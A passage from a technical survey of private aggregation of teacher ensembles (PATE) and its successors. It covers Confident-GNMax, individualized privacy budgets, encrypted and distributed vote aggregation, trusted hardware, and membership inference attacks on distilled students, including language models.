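The new aggregator, Confident-GNMax, first checks how strongly the teachers agree. It takes the highest vote count, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and compares the result with a threshold $T$. If the noisy count reaches $T$, the aggregator runs the Gaussian vote with a smaller standard deviation, $\sigma_2$, and returns the winning label. Otherwise it returns nothing, and the student discards the input.

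The check uses private votes, so it adds to the privacy loss on every query, answered or not. One teacher can change the highest count by at most one, so each check adds a divergence of $\lambda/(2\sigma_1^2)$. The MNIST experiment used 250 teachers, a threshold of 200, $\sigma_1=150$ and $\sigma_2=40$. With these settings, a check adds $\lambda/45{,}000$, while an answer adds up to $\lambda/1{,}600$, about 28 times as much.

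Noise this large makes the check a weak filter. A unanimous vote of 250 passes only 63 per cent of the time, and a winner with 125 votes passes 31 per cent of the time. For house numbers and census records, the team set the threshold at 300, above the number of teachers, with $\sigma_1=200$. A unanimous vote then passes 40 per cent of the time, and a winner with 125 votes 19 per cent. The check cannot reliably remove a bad query, but it raises the share of answered queries that have strong agreement.

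The MNIST student submitted 640 images and received answers to about 283. The total divergence at order 14 was 1.18. The 640 checks contributed about 0.20 and the answers about 0.98, compared with 2.48 for the answers under worst-case accounting. If the aggregator always stopped after 283 answers, the worst-case epsilon would be about 3.2, lower than the 3.6 for 100 answers with the original Laplace votes. The new design therefore has an advantage even without the data-dependent analysis.

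### Consulting the student

Strong teacher agreement on a label is of little use if the student already predicts that label. In the interactive version, the student first gives its own probability $p_j$ for each class. The aggregator adds noise to the largest value of $n_j-Mp_j$, where $n_j$ is the vote count for class $j$ and $M$ is the number of teachers, and checks whether the result reaches the threshold. If it does, the aggregator runs the Gaussian vote. If it does not, and the student is confident enough, the student's own prediction becomes the label. Otherwise, the student gets no label.

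Suppose 4,800 of 5,000 teachers read a small mark as a comma, and the student gives "comma" a probability of 0.9. That probability is equivalent to 4,500 votes, only 300 fewer than the teachers cast, so the check will probably fail. If it does, the student trains on "comma", and only the check adds to the privacy loss, because the student learned its own probabilities from labels that were already private.

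The team put the check before the confidence step so that the student would not reinforce its own mistakes, but the noise weakens this safeguard. If the student is 95 per cent sure that the mark is an apostrophe and gives "comma" the other 5 per cent, the difference for "comma" is 4,550. With the team's threshold of 3,500 and noise of 2,000, the check still misses the error about 30 per cent of the time, and the student then trains on it.

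A new student has no useful predictions for the interactive aggregator to check, so the team ran two rounds of queries. In the first, the student submitted 6,000 queries to the confident aggregator and got about 3,400 answers, for an epsilon of about 0.59. In the second, it submitted 10,000 more to the interactive aggregator. Checking whether to answer each query used between a third and a half of the privacy budget.

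### Results on four tasks

Glyph, the new task, consists of small greyscale images of 150 symbols drawn in more than 500,000 computer fonts. Some symbols are five times as common as others, and at least 10 per cent of the images are mislabelled. The team divided about 65 million images among 5,000 teachers, 13,000 each. For the other tasks, they reused the votes of the original 250 teachers. "Baseline" is the accuracy of a model trained on the sensitive data without privacy.

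| Data | Aggregator | Labels | Epsilon | Student | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Confident | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | Laplace | 500 | 5.04 | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| House numbers | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| House numbers | Confident | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult (census) | Laplace | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
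| Adult (census) | Confident | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Interactive, two rounds | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

Delta was 10⁻⁸ for Glyph, 10⁻⁶ for house numbers and 10⁻⁵ for the rest. Accuracy rose most on house numbers, by nine percentage points, where the student received six times as many labels as before at about the same epsilon. It rose by half a point on MNIST, where 100 labels had already been nearly enough.

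The Glyph figures in the table differ from some in the paper's text, which gives 73.5 per cent at an epsilon of 1.02 for the confident student and 10,422 answers for the interactive one. The answer counts may differ because one of them includes the student's own predictions.

Both private Glyph students remained well below the baseline. The team blamed the uneven classes and the mislabelled images, on which teachers rarely agree. A model trained on 200,000 queries reached only 77 per cent, so adding far more labels would close little of the gap. Among ensembles of 100 to 5,000 teachers, the larger ones tolerated more noise and had a lower epsilon for the same accuracy, as long as each teacher had enough data.

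In some experiments, students trained on the private labels did better than students trained on the same number of labels without noise or selection, probably because the check tends to select queries on which the teachers agree and are usually right.

The low epsilons rely heavily on data-dependent accounting. For the two private Glyph students, the standard composition theorem gives epsilons of 8.42 and 10.14 instead of 2.03 and 0.837. The team also searched for thresholds and noise levels that gave good results, and the epsilons exclude any privacy loss from that search.

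### The price of protecting epsilon

The data-dependent epsilon again needs its own noise before it can be published. One teacher's vote can change on every query, which could shift the total privacy loss by far more than the bound for one query. Papernot and colleagues therefore computed a smooth sensitivity for that total and scaled Gaussian noise to it.

| Data | Epsilon before protection | Epsilon including the cost of protection | Standard deviation of the added noise |
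|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.52 | 0.385 |
| House numbers | 4.96 | 5.45 | 0.350 |
| Adult | 1.68 | 2.09 | 0.263 |
| Glyph, confident | 2.07 | 2.29 | 0.152 |
| Glyph, interactive | 0.837 | 1.00 | 0.081 |

On MNIST, the divergence for the labels is 1.18, publishing the estimate adds 0.52, and the delta term adds 0.82. In the delta term, the team divided by the order, 14, but their theorem divides by 13. The epsilons should therefore be about 2.07 without publishing the estimate and 2.59 with it.

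Protection raised epsilon by 10 to 26 per cent. The team called these results somewhat optimistic because it had tuned some settings with full access to the data.

### Different budgets for different people

All of these designs give everyone the same epsilon, which has to suit the most cautious person in the data. *Individualized PATE* (Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues, 2022) lets people have different privacy budgets. It proposes that people choose a level such as "high" or "low", and that a regulator or ethics committee set the epsilon for each level.

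The first method, upsampling, gives a record with a larger privacy budget to several teachers. If $u$ teachers train on a record, it can change $u$ votes, so its worst-case divergence per answer is $u^2\lambda/\sigma^2$. The second method, weighting, trains each teacher only on records with the same budget and counts its vote $w$ times, so the divergence for those records is $w^2\lambda/\sigma^2$. A third method, in which the teachers of people who want more privacy skip some votes, produced poor results.

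Labelling stops when any group has used up its privacy budget, so the best weights make all the groups run out together. Mühl and colleagues found that weights proportional to the epsilons come close to this. Suppose half the records have a budget of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and the other half have $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. The weights, scaled to average 1, are 0.5 and 1.5. The half with the smaller budget then has a quarter of the privacy loss per answer that it would have with equal weights, so it can take part in about four times as many answers.

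The MNIST experiment came close to this estimate, with 890 labels instead of 257. The table shows the results of weighting with 250 teachers when half the records kept a budget of 0.69 and the other half had a larger one.

| Budget of the other half | Labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (ordinary PATE) | 257 | 88.70% |
| 1.39 | 492 | 93.08% |
| 2.08 | 890 | 94.68% |
| 2.77 | 1,239 | 96.32% |

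One figure in the paper attributes the 890 labels to upsampling, but the results table lists 414 for that method. On the census data, the same four budgets gave 88, 203, 349 and 530 labels, and accuracy rose from 79.85 to 82.84 per cent. These students trained only on the labelled inputs, without the semi-supervised methods of the earlier PATE papers, so the MNIST accuracies are lower than in those papers.

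The gain in labels is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. When a quarter of the MNIST records had a budget of 1.39, upsampling produced 158 labels, fewer than ordinary PATE, yet its student reached 92.32 per cent accuracy. Weighting with a quarter of the records at 2.08 produced 474 labels, but its student reached only 88.94 per cent. Accuracy can evidently differ by several points for reasons other than the number of labels.

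The absolute label counts also look too high for such small budgets. With the same threshold and noise as in 2018, even unanimous votes pass the check only 63 per cent of the time, so 257 answers require about 400 checks. Under the conversion that both teams used, those checks alone have an epsilon of about 0.66, leaving almost none of the 0.69 budget for the answers. The counts may omit the privacy loss from the checks. That omission would affect both ordinary PATE and the new methods, so the comparison between them could still hold.

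Upsampling is impractical for phones because it copies one person's records to other people's teachers. It also needs more teachers, and the approach already trains 250 networks for MNIST. *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) criticises the approach for its memory and computing requirements. *Have it your way* (2023) avoids teachers by applying individual privacy budgets to noisy training of a single model. Weighting suits phones better, since each phone already trains its own teacher and the aggregator only has to multiply that teacher's vote by a weight. If a phone holds several people's data, its weight has to suit the person who wants the most privacy.

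Larger budgets also give people more influence over what the student learns. Mühl and colleagues tested this on the census data by giving larger budgets only to people with high incomes, about a quarter of the records. In ordinary PATE with a budget of 0.69, the student correctly classified 98 per cent of low earners but only 25 per cent of high earners. When all the high earners had a budget of 2.77, it correctly classified 74 per cent of low earners and 84 per cent of high earners. This helped the group that the student had classified less accurately, but giving the larger budgets to low earners instead would probably have made the imbalance worse.

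## 2020 to 2021: removing the need to trust the aggregator

PATE and its 2018 successor protect people's privacy from anyone who sees the student model, but the aggregator still receives every teacher's exact vote. It can use a teacher's votes to train a rough copy of that teacher, or to test whether a particular record was in the teacher's training data. Even an honest aggregator is a risk, because intruders could steal whatever it holds. Grivet Sébert, Pinot and colleagues (2020) raise this concern in *SPEED*, where they imagine hospitals letting an institution such as the World Health Organization combine their models' diagnoses.

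The aggregator also controls the noise. Suppose it knows how every teacher but one voted. If the last teacher votes for cat, the count is 100 for cat and 80 for dog. If it votes for dog, the count is 99 to 81. The aggregator adds 19 votes to dog and claims they are noise. Cat then wins 100 to 99 if the teacher voted for cat, and dog wins 100 to 99 if it voted for dog, so the announced label reveals the teacher's vote. For this reason, Grivet Sébert and colleagues consider noise from a malicious aggregator worse for privacy than no noise at all.

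### Noise from a thousand teachers

Suppose 1,000 teachers vote on each query, and the privacy guarantee needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40 on every count. A trusted aggregator would add this noise with one draw per count. If the teachers add it themselves, each one needs a standard deviation of only $40/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 1.3, because the variances of independent Gaussian draws add up.

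Noise of 1.3 does little to hide a single vote. With two classes, an aggregator that saw one teacher's noisy answer could guess the vote correctly 71 per cent of the time. If the teacher answered the same query ten times, with fresh noise each time, the figure would be 96 per cent. Distributed noise therefore needs cryptography that lets the aggregator work with the total without reading the individual answers.

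Without the cryptography, each teacher has to add the full 40. The noise on the total is then $40\sqrt{1000}$, or about 1,265, which is more than the total number of votes. A class with 800 votes would lose to a class with 200 in 37 per cent of draws. Local noise works better in larger groups, because the votes grow in proportion to the number of teachers and the noise only with its square root. But it would need a million teachers to bring the noise down to 4 per cent of the votes, which central noise achieves with 1,000.

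| Noise | Each teacher adds | Noise on the total | Noise on the total that an attacker doesn't know if half the teachers collude | What the aggregator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | nothing | 40 | 40 | exact votes |
| Distributed | about 1.3 | 40 | about 28 | only what the cryptography reveals |
| Local | 40 | about 1,265 | about 894 | noisy votes |

Distributed noise gives less protection when teachers collude, because anyone who knows a teacher's share of the noise can subtract it. If half of the teachers pass their shares to an attacker, the standard deviation of the remaining noise falls from 40 to $40\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 28. For 100 answers and a delta of 0.00001, the worst-case epsilon then rises from 1.76 to about 2.5. To prevent this, each teacher can add noise with a standard deviation of 1.8, so that the honest half supplies the full 40. If nobody colludes, the total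 is then 57, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

Laplace noise can also be split among $n$ teachers. A Laplace draw is the difference between two independent exponential draws with the same scale, and an exponential draw is a gamma draw with shape 1. Adding independent gamma draws with the same scale adds their shapes, so each teacher draws two gamma numbers with shape $1/n$ and uses the difference as its share. The $n$ shares sum to exactly one Laplace draw.

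Individual Laplace shares hide votes even less well than Gaussian ones. With 250 teachers and a total scale of 10, a share has a standard deviation of about 0.9, but this comes from rare large values. About 98 per cent of shares change a count by less than half a vote, so anyone who saw the separate answers could read most of the votes.

### Encrypted votes and a blind count

Grivet Sébert and colleagues used these Laplace shares to run PATE's vote without a trusted aggregator. The student creates a pair of keys, gives the teachers the encryption key and keeps the decryption key. To answer a query, a teacher writes a 1 for its chosen class and a 0 for every other class, adds a noise share to each entry, encrypts the list and sends it to the aggregator. The encryption is homomorphic, so the aggregator can calculate with the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It adds up the lists to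 get the encrypted noisy counts.

The aggregator must then find the largest count without seeing any of the counts. It subtracts every count from every other and applies an operation that returns an encrypted 1 if the difference is positive and an encrypted 0 if not. With ten classes, the winner is the class that collects nine 1s. One more comparison produces a list with a single 1 in the winner's position, and the student decrypts this list.

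Encryption that needs much less computation would be enough if the student received all the noisy counts and found the winner itself. The team rejected this because it would lose PATE's data-dependent reduction in privacy loss and so weaken the guarantee.

A query with ten classes took just under 4 seconds on one laptop processor, so 100 queries took about 6.5 minutes. The time grows with the square of the number of classes, so a query with the 150 symbols of the Glyph task would take about 16 minutes, although the aggregator can process many queries in parallel. The blind search also makes mistakes when two counts are very close. It agreed with an ordinary count on 99.4 per cent of the MNIST queries, and on 90 per cent when the teachers voted at random. The team assumed that these errors do not affect the privacy guarantee.

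That guarantee depends on the fraction of teachers who keep their noise secret. If some Gaussian shares are missing, the rest still add up to Gaussian noise with a smaller variance. But a partial sum of Laplace shares does not have a Laplace distribution, so the team had to prove a new bound. They tested it with 250 teachers and noise of scale 10, using 100 labels for MNIST and 500 for house numbers, with a delta of 0.00001. In the tests, the colluding teachers added no noise.

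| Teachers who keep their noise secret | MNIST epsilon | MNIST accuracy | House-number epsilon | House-number accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.41 | 95.9% | 4.73 | 83.5% |
| 90 per cent | 1.66 | 96.0% | 5.59 | 83.8% |
| 70 per cent | 2.37 | 96.1% | 8.16 | 84.6% |
| No privacy protection | none | 96.2% | none | 84.7% |

With a trusted aggregator and the same noise, the accuracies were 95.95 and 83.7 per cent, so the cryptography barely reduced accuracy. The MNIST accuracies varied by two to three percentage points between runs, so the differences in that column mean little. Most of the MNIST students scored between 97.5 and 98.5 per cent, but a few scored only about 90.

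The epsilons depend on the votes. The formula in the original PATE paper, which holds for any votes, gives 13.6 instead of 1.41 for the same noise and 100 labels. Grivet Sébert and colleagues also found that, with 90 per cent of the noise secret, epsilon on MNIST approached about 2.87 as the noise shrank to zero. A vote without noise has no differential privacy guarantee, because on some datasets a single teacher decides the result. Epsilon stayed finite here only because no single teacher could have changed the winner of any of these 100 votes.

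The hospitals in this design no longer need to trust the aggregator with their votes or the noise. But the aggregator must still carry out the computation correctly, and it must not collude with the student. With the student's key, it could decrypt every answer as it arrived and read most of the votes.

### A guardian that adds noise to votes it cannot read

These designs assume that the queries are public. A hospital that wants a second opinion on a patient cannot show the patient's record to other hospitals. *CaPC Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that also keeps the query secret. Each hospital has its own model and can ask the others for labels to retrain it, so there is no separate student.

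1. The querying hospital encrypts the patient's record and sends it to the others. Each of them runs its model on the encrypted record and gets encrypted scores for the classes.
2. The querying hospital and each answering hospital jointly turn the scores into a vote and split it into two random-looking numbers. A vote of 1 might become 734 and −733. The querying hospital keeps one number, and the answering hospital sends the other to a third party, the privacy guardian.
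3. The guardian adds up its numbers for each class and adds Laplace or Gaussian noise. The querying hospital adds up its own numbers. The two then use a garbled circuit, a technique for computing a result from two parties' inputs without either one seeing the other's. The querying hospital learns the winning class, and the guardian learns nothing.

This gives the accuracy of central noise without showing anyone the votes, but the hospitals have to trust the guardian to add the noise and not collude with anyone. If the guardian and the querying hospital combined their numbers, they could work out every hospital's exact vote, since 734 and −733 add up to 1. Hospitals that collude without the guardian can't see the others' models, but epsilon grows in proportion to the number that collude.

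Running a model on encrypted data took 100 to 1,000 times as long as running it normally. With a small test network, this step took 14 seconds at the lowest security setting and 29 seconds at the next, while the rest of the protocol took about 0.15 seconds. At the lowest setting, a hospital that queried 249 others one after another would wait about an hour for each label, although it could query them in parallel.

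The experiments on house numbers used 250 parties. Three of them sent about 550 queries each, and their models improved by 1.92 percentage points on average at an epsilon of 2. When the parties used three different kinds of network, the improvement was 2.64 points. The epsilon covers what one querying party learns, so if all three shared their labels, the simple composition rule would give a total of 6. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, 50 parties gained 4.09 points, but at an epsilon of 20, which is too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

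The gain on house numbers grew from 0.62 points with 150 parties to 3.87 points with 400, while epsilon fell from 3.50 to 1.91. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of a larger group because the total amount of data was fixed, so each party in a larger group had less data and a weaker model to improve.

The gains were larger when some classes were scarce. When the researchers removed 90 per cent of the data for the digits 1 and 2, the labels raised the average accuracy per class by up to 5.67 points.

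To make the method work with fewer than 50 parties, Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggested that each party split its data and train several models. The additional votes would allow more noise. But a hospital with several votes could change several counts, so the same epsilon would protect one record instead of the whole hospital.

### Two servers that each hold half of the count

*SEDML* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2021) is much faster because it replaces homomorphic encryption with two servers run by different cloud companies. Each teacher splits every entry of its vote into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each server. Each server adds up the numbers it receives to get one of two shares of every count, and neither share reveals anything by itself.

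The servers compare two counts by subtracting one from the other and computing only the sign of the difference, which also stays split between the servers. They find the highest count this way, and one server adds Gaussian noise to its half of that count. As in the 2018 aggregator, the servers then check whether the noisy count reaches a threshold. If it does, the same server adds new noise to all the counts, the servers find the highest noisy count, and the student receives both halves of the winning class's number. The servers learn which queries passed the check but not the labels.

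For 1,000 queries with ten classes, this took 47 seconds, and the servers exchanged 61 megabytes. The encrypted vote of Grivet Sébert and colleagues would take 65 minutes for as many queries, also on a laptop processor. The time for Gao and colleagues' method grows in proportion to the number of classes, so a query with the 150 Glyph symbols would take less than a second. However, they ran everything on one machine. Comparisons require many short exchanges between the servers, so network delays would add to the time if two cloud companies ran them.

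The students were about as accurate as those trained on an unencrypted vote, at epsilons of 2.04, 5.035 and 8.03. The paper's theorem gives an epsilon of about 0.2 for a single query, with a delta of 0.00001 and the noise levels that Papernot and colleagues used for MNIST in 2018 (150 for the check and 40 for the vote). If 1,000 queries all passed the check, the total epsilon would be about 7 in the worst case.

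People have to trust that the two companies will not collude, because together they could read every vote. Gao and colleagues argue that established companies would not risk their reputations. Even without collusion, the server that adds the noise has the exact noise values, so the noise does not protect anyone from that server if it also obtains the labels or the student. Grivet Sébert and colleagues had the teachers generate the noise for this reason. Alternatively, both servers could add the full amount, which would raise the total noise from 40 to 57.

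### Votes in place of model updates

In ordinary federated learning, devices repeatedly send updates to a shared model's parameters. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Voting-Based Approaches for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, proposed that devices vote on labels instead. Each of $N$ devices trains its own model, adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2/N$ to each entry of its vote, and takes part in a secure computation that reveals only the winning label. The server needs some unlabelled data from the setting where it will use the student.

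The devices don't have to trust the server, but they rely on the secure computation and on each other to add noise. The experiments assumed a suitable protocol, so the paper gives no running time for it. For 500 queries and ten classes, each device sends 5,000 numbers, not counting the protocol's own messages, whereas an update to AlexNet, the image network used in the experiments, has about 60 million per round. The paper leaves out the 2018 check for agreement, partly because an attacker in a federated system can watch the network traffic.

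The experiments compared the votes with noisy averaging of parameter updates. In the first two rows of the table, the labels were for 500 images of postal digits, and the devices held house numbers or handwritten digits. In the second row, the devices also trained on the server's unlabelled images to adapt to the style of those images.

| Data on the devices | Devices | Averaging without privacy | Averaging with noise | Votes with noise |
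|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers or handwritten digits | 200 | 87.6% | 76.3% at epsilon 3.7 | 83.8% at epsilon 3.6 |
| The same, with adaptation | 200 | 86.9% | 71.2% at epsilon 3.6 | 92.5% at epsilon 2.8 |
| Photographs of celebrities | 300 | 84.9% | 83.2% at epsilon 4.0 | 85.0% at epsilon 4.0 |
| Handwritten digits, six kinds per device | 100 | 97.8% | 84.2% at epsilon 4.3 | 95.1% at epsilon 4.3 |

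The last row tests teachers that have never seen some of the classes, a problem phones are likely to have. Voting still worked well. The data-dependent analysis lowered epsilon from 3.6 to 2.7 in the first row but did not lower it in the last, because devices that lacked a digit could not vote for it, so the winner's lead was smaller. These devices held at least 600 images each. In a separate test with 100 devices, both methods failed when each device had fewer than 50 images.

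These epsilons protect everything on a device, but the guarantee covers only adding or removing a device. This is why the Renyi divergence of order $\lambda$ after $Q$ answers is $Q\lambda/(2\sigma^2)$ for a device, half the $Q\lambda/\sigma^2$ for a single record. If the guarantee covers replacing the data on a device, the two figures are the same, and the epsilon of 3.6 in the first row becomes about 5.5. That experiment also used a delta of 0.001, only five times smaller than one divided by the number of devices. If delta is also lowered to 0.00001, epsilon is nearly 7.

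Protecting a whole device makes little sense with only five hospitals, because five votes are too few to hide any one of them. For such cases, Zhu and colleagues proposed protecting single records with a nearest-neighbour vote. Each hospital uses a public network to find the $k$ records most similar to the query and reports how often each label occurs among them, so one record changes only a small part of the answer. In a test with five devices and images in different styles, the method reached 55.8 per cent accuracy on clip art at an epsilon of 4.4, compared with 44.2 per cent for noisy training at the same epsilon and 81.8 per cent for training without privacy.

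The record-level results are hard to check. The published algorithm divides each device's counts by $k$, so with three devices a class could get at most three votes, while the noise had a standard deviation of 15. Labels this noisy could not have trained a student to the reported 75.4 per cent. The experiment probably used undivided counts, in which case the paper's theorem does not directly give the experiment's epsilon.

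### Teachers that drop out

Phones lose their connection or run out of battery during a computation. Losing a phone's vote does little harm by itself, but its share of the noise is lost too. If 100 of 1,000 teachers leave, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 40 to about 38. To keep it at 40 after losing 30 per cent of the teachers, each one has to add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.5, which makes the total about 48 when nobody leaves. Collusion between teachers also reduces the noise, so a designer must allow for both collusion and departures.

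In the encrypted vote of Grivet Sébert and colleagues, the aggregator can add up whatever answers arrive. The privacy guarantee treats a teacher that sends no noise the same as one that reveals its noise, and the teachers only need to agree in advance on the largest number of failures to allow for. *Privacy-Enhanced Knowledge Transfer with Collaborative Split Learning over Teacher Ensembles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless lists the system as unable to handle dropouts. That description fits CaPC better, because its querying party must stay online throughout the exchange for each answer. Gao and colleagues let teachers go offline as soon as they have sent their votes. An earlier two-server system by Xiang and co-authors stopped working if a single teacher failed to take part.

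Dropouts are a bigger problem for secure aggregation, in which phones hide their values with random masks. For example, two phones agree on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. The server receives two numbers that are meaningless on their own, but the masks cancel in the sum. If the second phone drops out before sending its value, the first phone's mask stays in the total and ruins it.

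In the usual remedy, from a protocol by Bonawitz and co-authors, the phones give each other pieces of their masks at the start, so that if some drop out, the remaining phones can help the server remove any masks that did not cancel. But a dishonest server could then claim that a phone had dropped out, ask the others for its mask, and use it to read the value the phone had sent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy, explains that each phone prevents this by using two masks, one for recovering from dropouts and one for privacy, and the server can ask the others to reconstruct only one of them.

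Liu and colleagues applied a similar idea to the teachers' votes. They used Shamir secret sharing, which hides a number as the value of a random polynomial at zero and gives each participant one point on the curve. Any $t$ participants can recover the number, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. If some teachers leave, the others can still finish the vote, and each teacher adjusts its noise in advance for expected dropouts. The method also protects the teachers when the student colludes with the aggregator.

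### Secure aggregation in 2026

By 2026, the standard way to avoid a trusted aggregator in federated learning was to combine noise from the devices with secure aggregation. Most of these systems add up model updates, but the same protocols can add up votes or soft labels, which are much shorter lists of numbers. The cryptography works with whole numbers, so designers often replace Gaussian noise with a whole-number version such as the discrete Gaussian. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) lists several such systems, most of which trained small networks or linear models.

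In Wei and colleagues' own system, devices add Laplace noise to their updates and split the result among several servers, and a final server sees only the total. They report much better accuracy than with local noise alone. Splitting the noisy updates cannot reduce the noise in their sum, so any gain must come from each device adding less noise. The devices then have to trust the servers not to combine the pieces of any one device's update.

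Dropouts are still an active research problem. In *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (October 2026), Zhu, Wan and Caire calculated how much communication and shared randomness secure aggregation needs when users drop out. Their protocol adapts to the dropouts that occur, so it does not always have to send enough data for the worst case.

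The fake devices that Boenisch and colleagues used against secure aggregation also work against distributed noise. A company that controls 999 of the 1,000 phones can subtract their noise along with their votes, which leaves one real vote with noise of only 1.3.

### Trusted hardware as the aggregator

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program while preventing the computer's operator from reading the data inside. An aggregator that runs in one can add central noise to exact votes. Phones don't have to add shares of the noise, so none is lost when a phone drops out, and the calculation is much faster than with encrypted numbers. But people have to trust the hardware and the program, and anyone who breaks into the environment can see all the votes.

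Google designed On-Device Personalization, a system for training models on data from Android phones, so that phones sent their results, such as gradients, to a trusted aggregator. The aggregator combined them, added noise and passed the result to the app developer's server. The guarantee was meant to hide everything about any one user, even if the developer colluded with all the other users. A sum of soft labels would fit the same design. Google cautioned that existing environments may let a project's administrators see the data inside, and proposed extra features to prevent this and to let others check it.

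In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) announced on 17 October 2025 that Google would retire the system along with several other privacy tools, citing low adoption and feedback about their expected value. He did not mention any security problem. Google's (2025) status page lists the Android system under "Deprecate and remove". Google's developer reference, *android.adservices.ondevicepersonalization*, lists the interfaces as added in version 35 of Android's programming interface and deprecated in version 37. Google tells developers to stop building on them, says that future Android releases will not support them, and offers no direct replacement.

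## 2022 to 2025: attacks on distilled students and noisy votes

Encryption, secure aggregation and trusted hardware can hide the teachers' votes from the aggregator, but they don't change what the aggregator releases. An outsider can usually access the student, and sometimes the aggregator's answers to queries. From 2022, researchers attacked both. A student that learns from labels without noise, as in Shin's 2016 design, can reveal which records its teacher trained on, they found, and noisy answers can reveal how the teachers voted.

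### Finding a teacher's records through its student

Jagielski and colleagues tested membership inference on students that had never seen their teacher's data. They adapted the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, in which the attacker rehearses on models of their own:

1. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on data similar to the victim's, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
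2. The attacker notes the score that each shadow model gives to the record's correct class, and fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that had the record and another to the rest.
3. The attacker queries the victim's model on the record and checks which distribution makes its score more likely.

To attack a student, the attacker simulates the distillation process by training shadow teachers, using them to label the student's inputs, and training shadow students on those labels. This requires knowing the student's inputs, which is realistic when the auxiliary data is public.

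The tests used CIFAR-10 photographs, Wikipedia text, shopping records and hospital records. For CIFAR-10, the researchers removed 5,275 near-duplicates, then gave 30,000 images to the teacher and 14,725 others to the student. On average, the attack worked less well on students than on teachers, but some records gained little protection. For 5 per cent of the records in each dataset, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points for the photographs, 5 for the shopping records and 4 for the hospital records. Records that were easy to identify from the teacher tended to be easy to identify from the student.

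To find out how the information got through, Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that uses only the teacher's labels on the student's inputs and never queries any model on the record itself. In one test, the attack used the teacher's labels on ten other images to guess whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training data. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red colours, and a teacher trained on the parrot labelled them as slightly more "bird-like". The attack reached 78 per cent accuracy for a yellow car and 74 per cent for a yellow truck.

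The attack used the probability of the target's class, "bird", even for images of something else. When it used the probability of each image's own class, and used all the images rather than the ten most informative, it did no better than chance. The small probabilities of wrong answers, which made soft labels useful for training Hinton's student models, therefore also carry much of the private information.

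The parrot is a favourable case for the attack. Over all the CIFAR-10 records, the attack identified 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, which is ten times better than guessing but exposes few members. Attacking the student worked better than attacking the labels, although the student can't contain any information about the teacher's data that the labels lack. Training seems to gather information scattered over many labels and make it easier to extract.

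### What strengthens or weakens the attack

When the researchers put the near-duplicates back into CIFAR-10, the teacher's records with a near-copy among the student's inputs became much easier for an attacker to identify. A company that labels photographs from the same source as its users' photographs would probably face this problem.

Temperature had a mild effect. Lowering it from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of members that the attack caught by a factor of about four, at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, and barely changed the student's accuracy. At a temperature of 0.1, phone 1's label of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 would become almost a hard label, with a probability above 0.9999 for "cat". This suggests that hard labels reveal less than soft ones but are still not safe. A low temperature helps only against someone who has the student but not the labels, because anyone with the labels can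 reverse the scaling. An earlier defence by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr relied on high temperatures. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that this defence looked safer because its students were less accurate.

An attacker can also poison the teacher's training data, for instance by adding mislabelled copies of the target record. Poisoning made records easier to identify from the teacher, and leakage through the labels rose in the same proportion, so distillation did not reduce the effect. Distillation also failed to protect the student's own inputs. An attacker who had to build a substitute for the teacher could still identify up to 1% of them at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If the auxiliary data comes from people, those people need protection too.

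All of these experiments used a single teacher, and Jagielski and colleagues left ensembles to later work. Averaging should weaken the attack considerably. With a hundred phones, one owner's parrot would move the averaged label by only a hundredth as much, and differences between the other phones would help hide the change. But a server that surrounds a real phone with fake ones can recover that phone's own labels and attack it as a single teacher. Researchers have since attacked the logits that devices share in federated training.

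### Students that are language models

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on language models in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They split 11,000 instructions and answers, written by employees of the software company Databricks, into two halves, trained a large model on one half, and used the other to distill it into smaller models. They tested three model families, six distillation methods and seven attacks. They measured the attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member than to a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

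No distillation method protected the teacher's half of the data. Against the largest students in two of the families, the best attack reached an AUC of at least 0.60 and 0.64 respectively, whatever the method, and the highest AUC was 0.83. But the attacks were much weaker at low false alarm rates. At 5 per cent, they identified an average of 7.4 per cent of the members through the largest GPT-2 student. The teachers had also overfitted badly. The best attack on the GPT-2 teacher itself had an AUC of 0.98, so the teacher had a lot of membership information to pass on. A phone's teacher, which trains on only a few hundred examples, might overfit just as badly.

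Smaller students leaked less, with the average AUC falling from 0.61 for the largest GPT-2 student to 0.58 for the smallest, which was also less capable. When the student generated all of its own training text instead of using public text, the AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.76 in one family and from 0.76 to 0.83 in another. Shin's student also generates its own training text.

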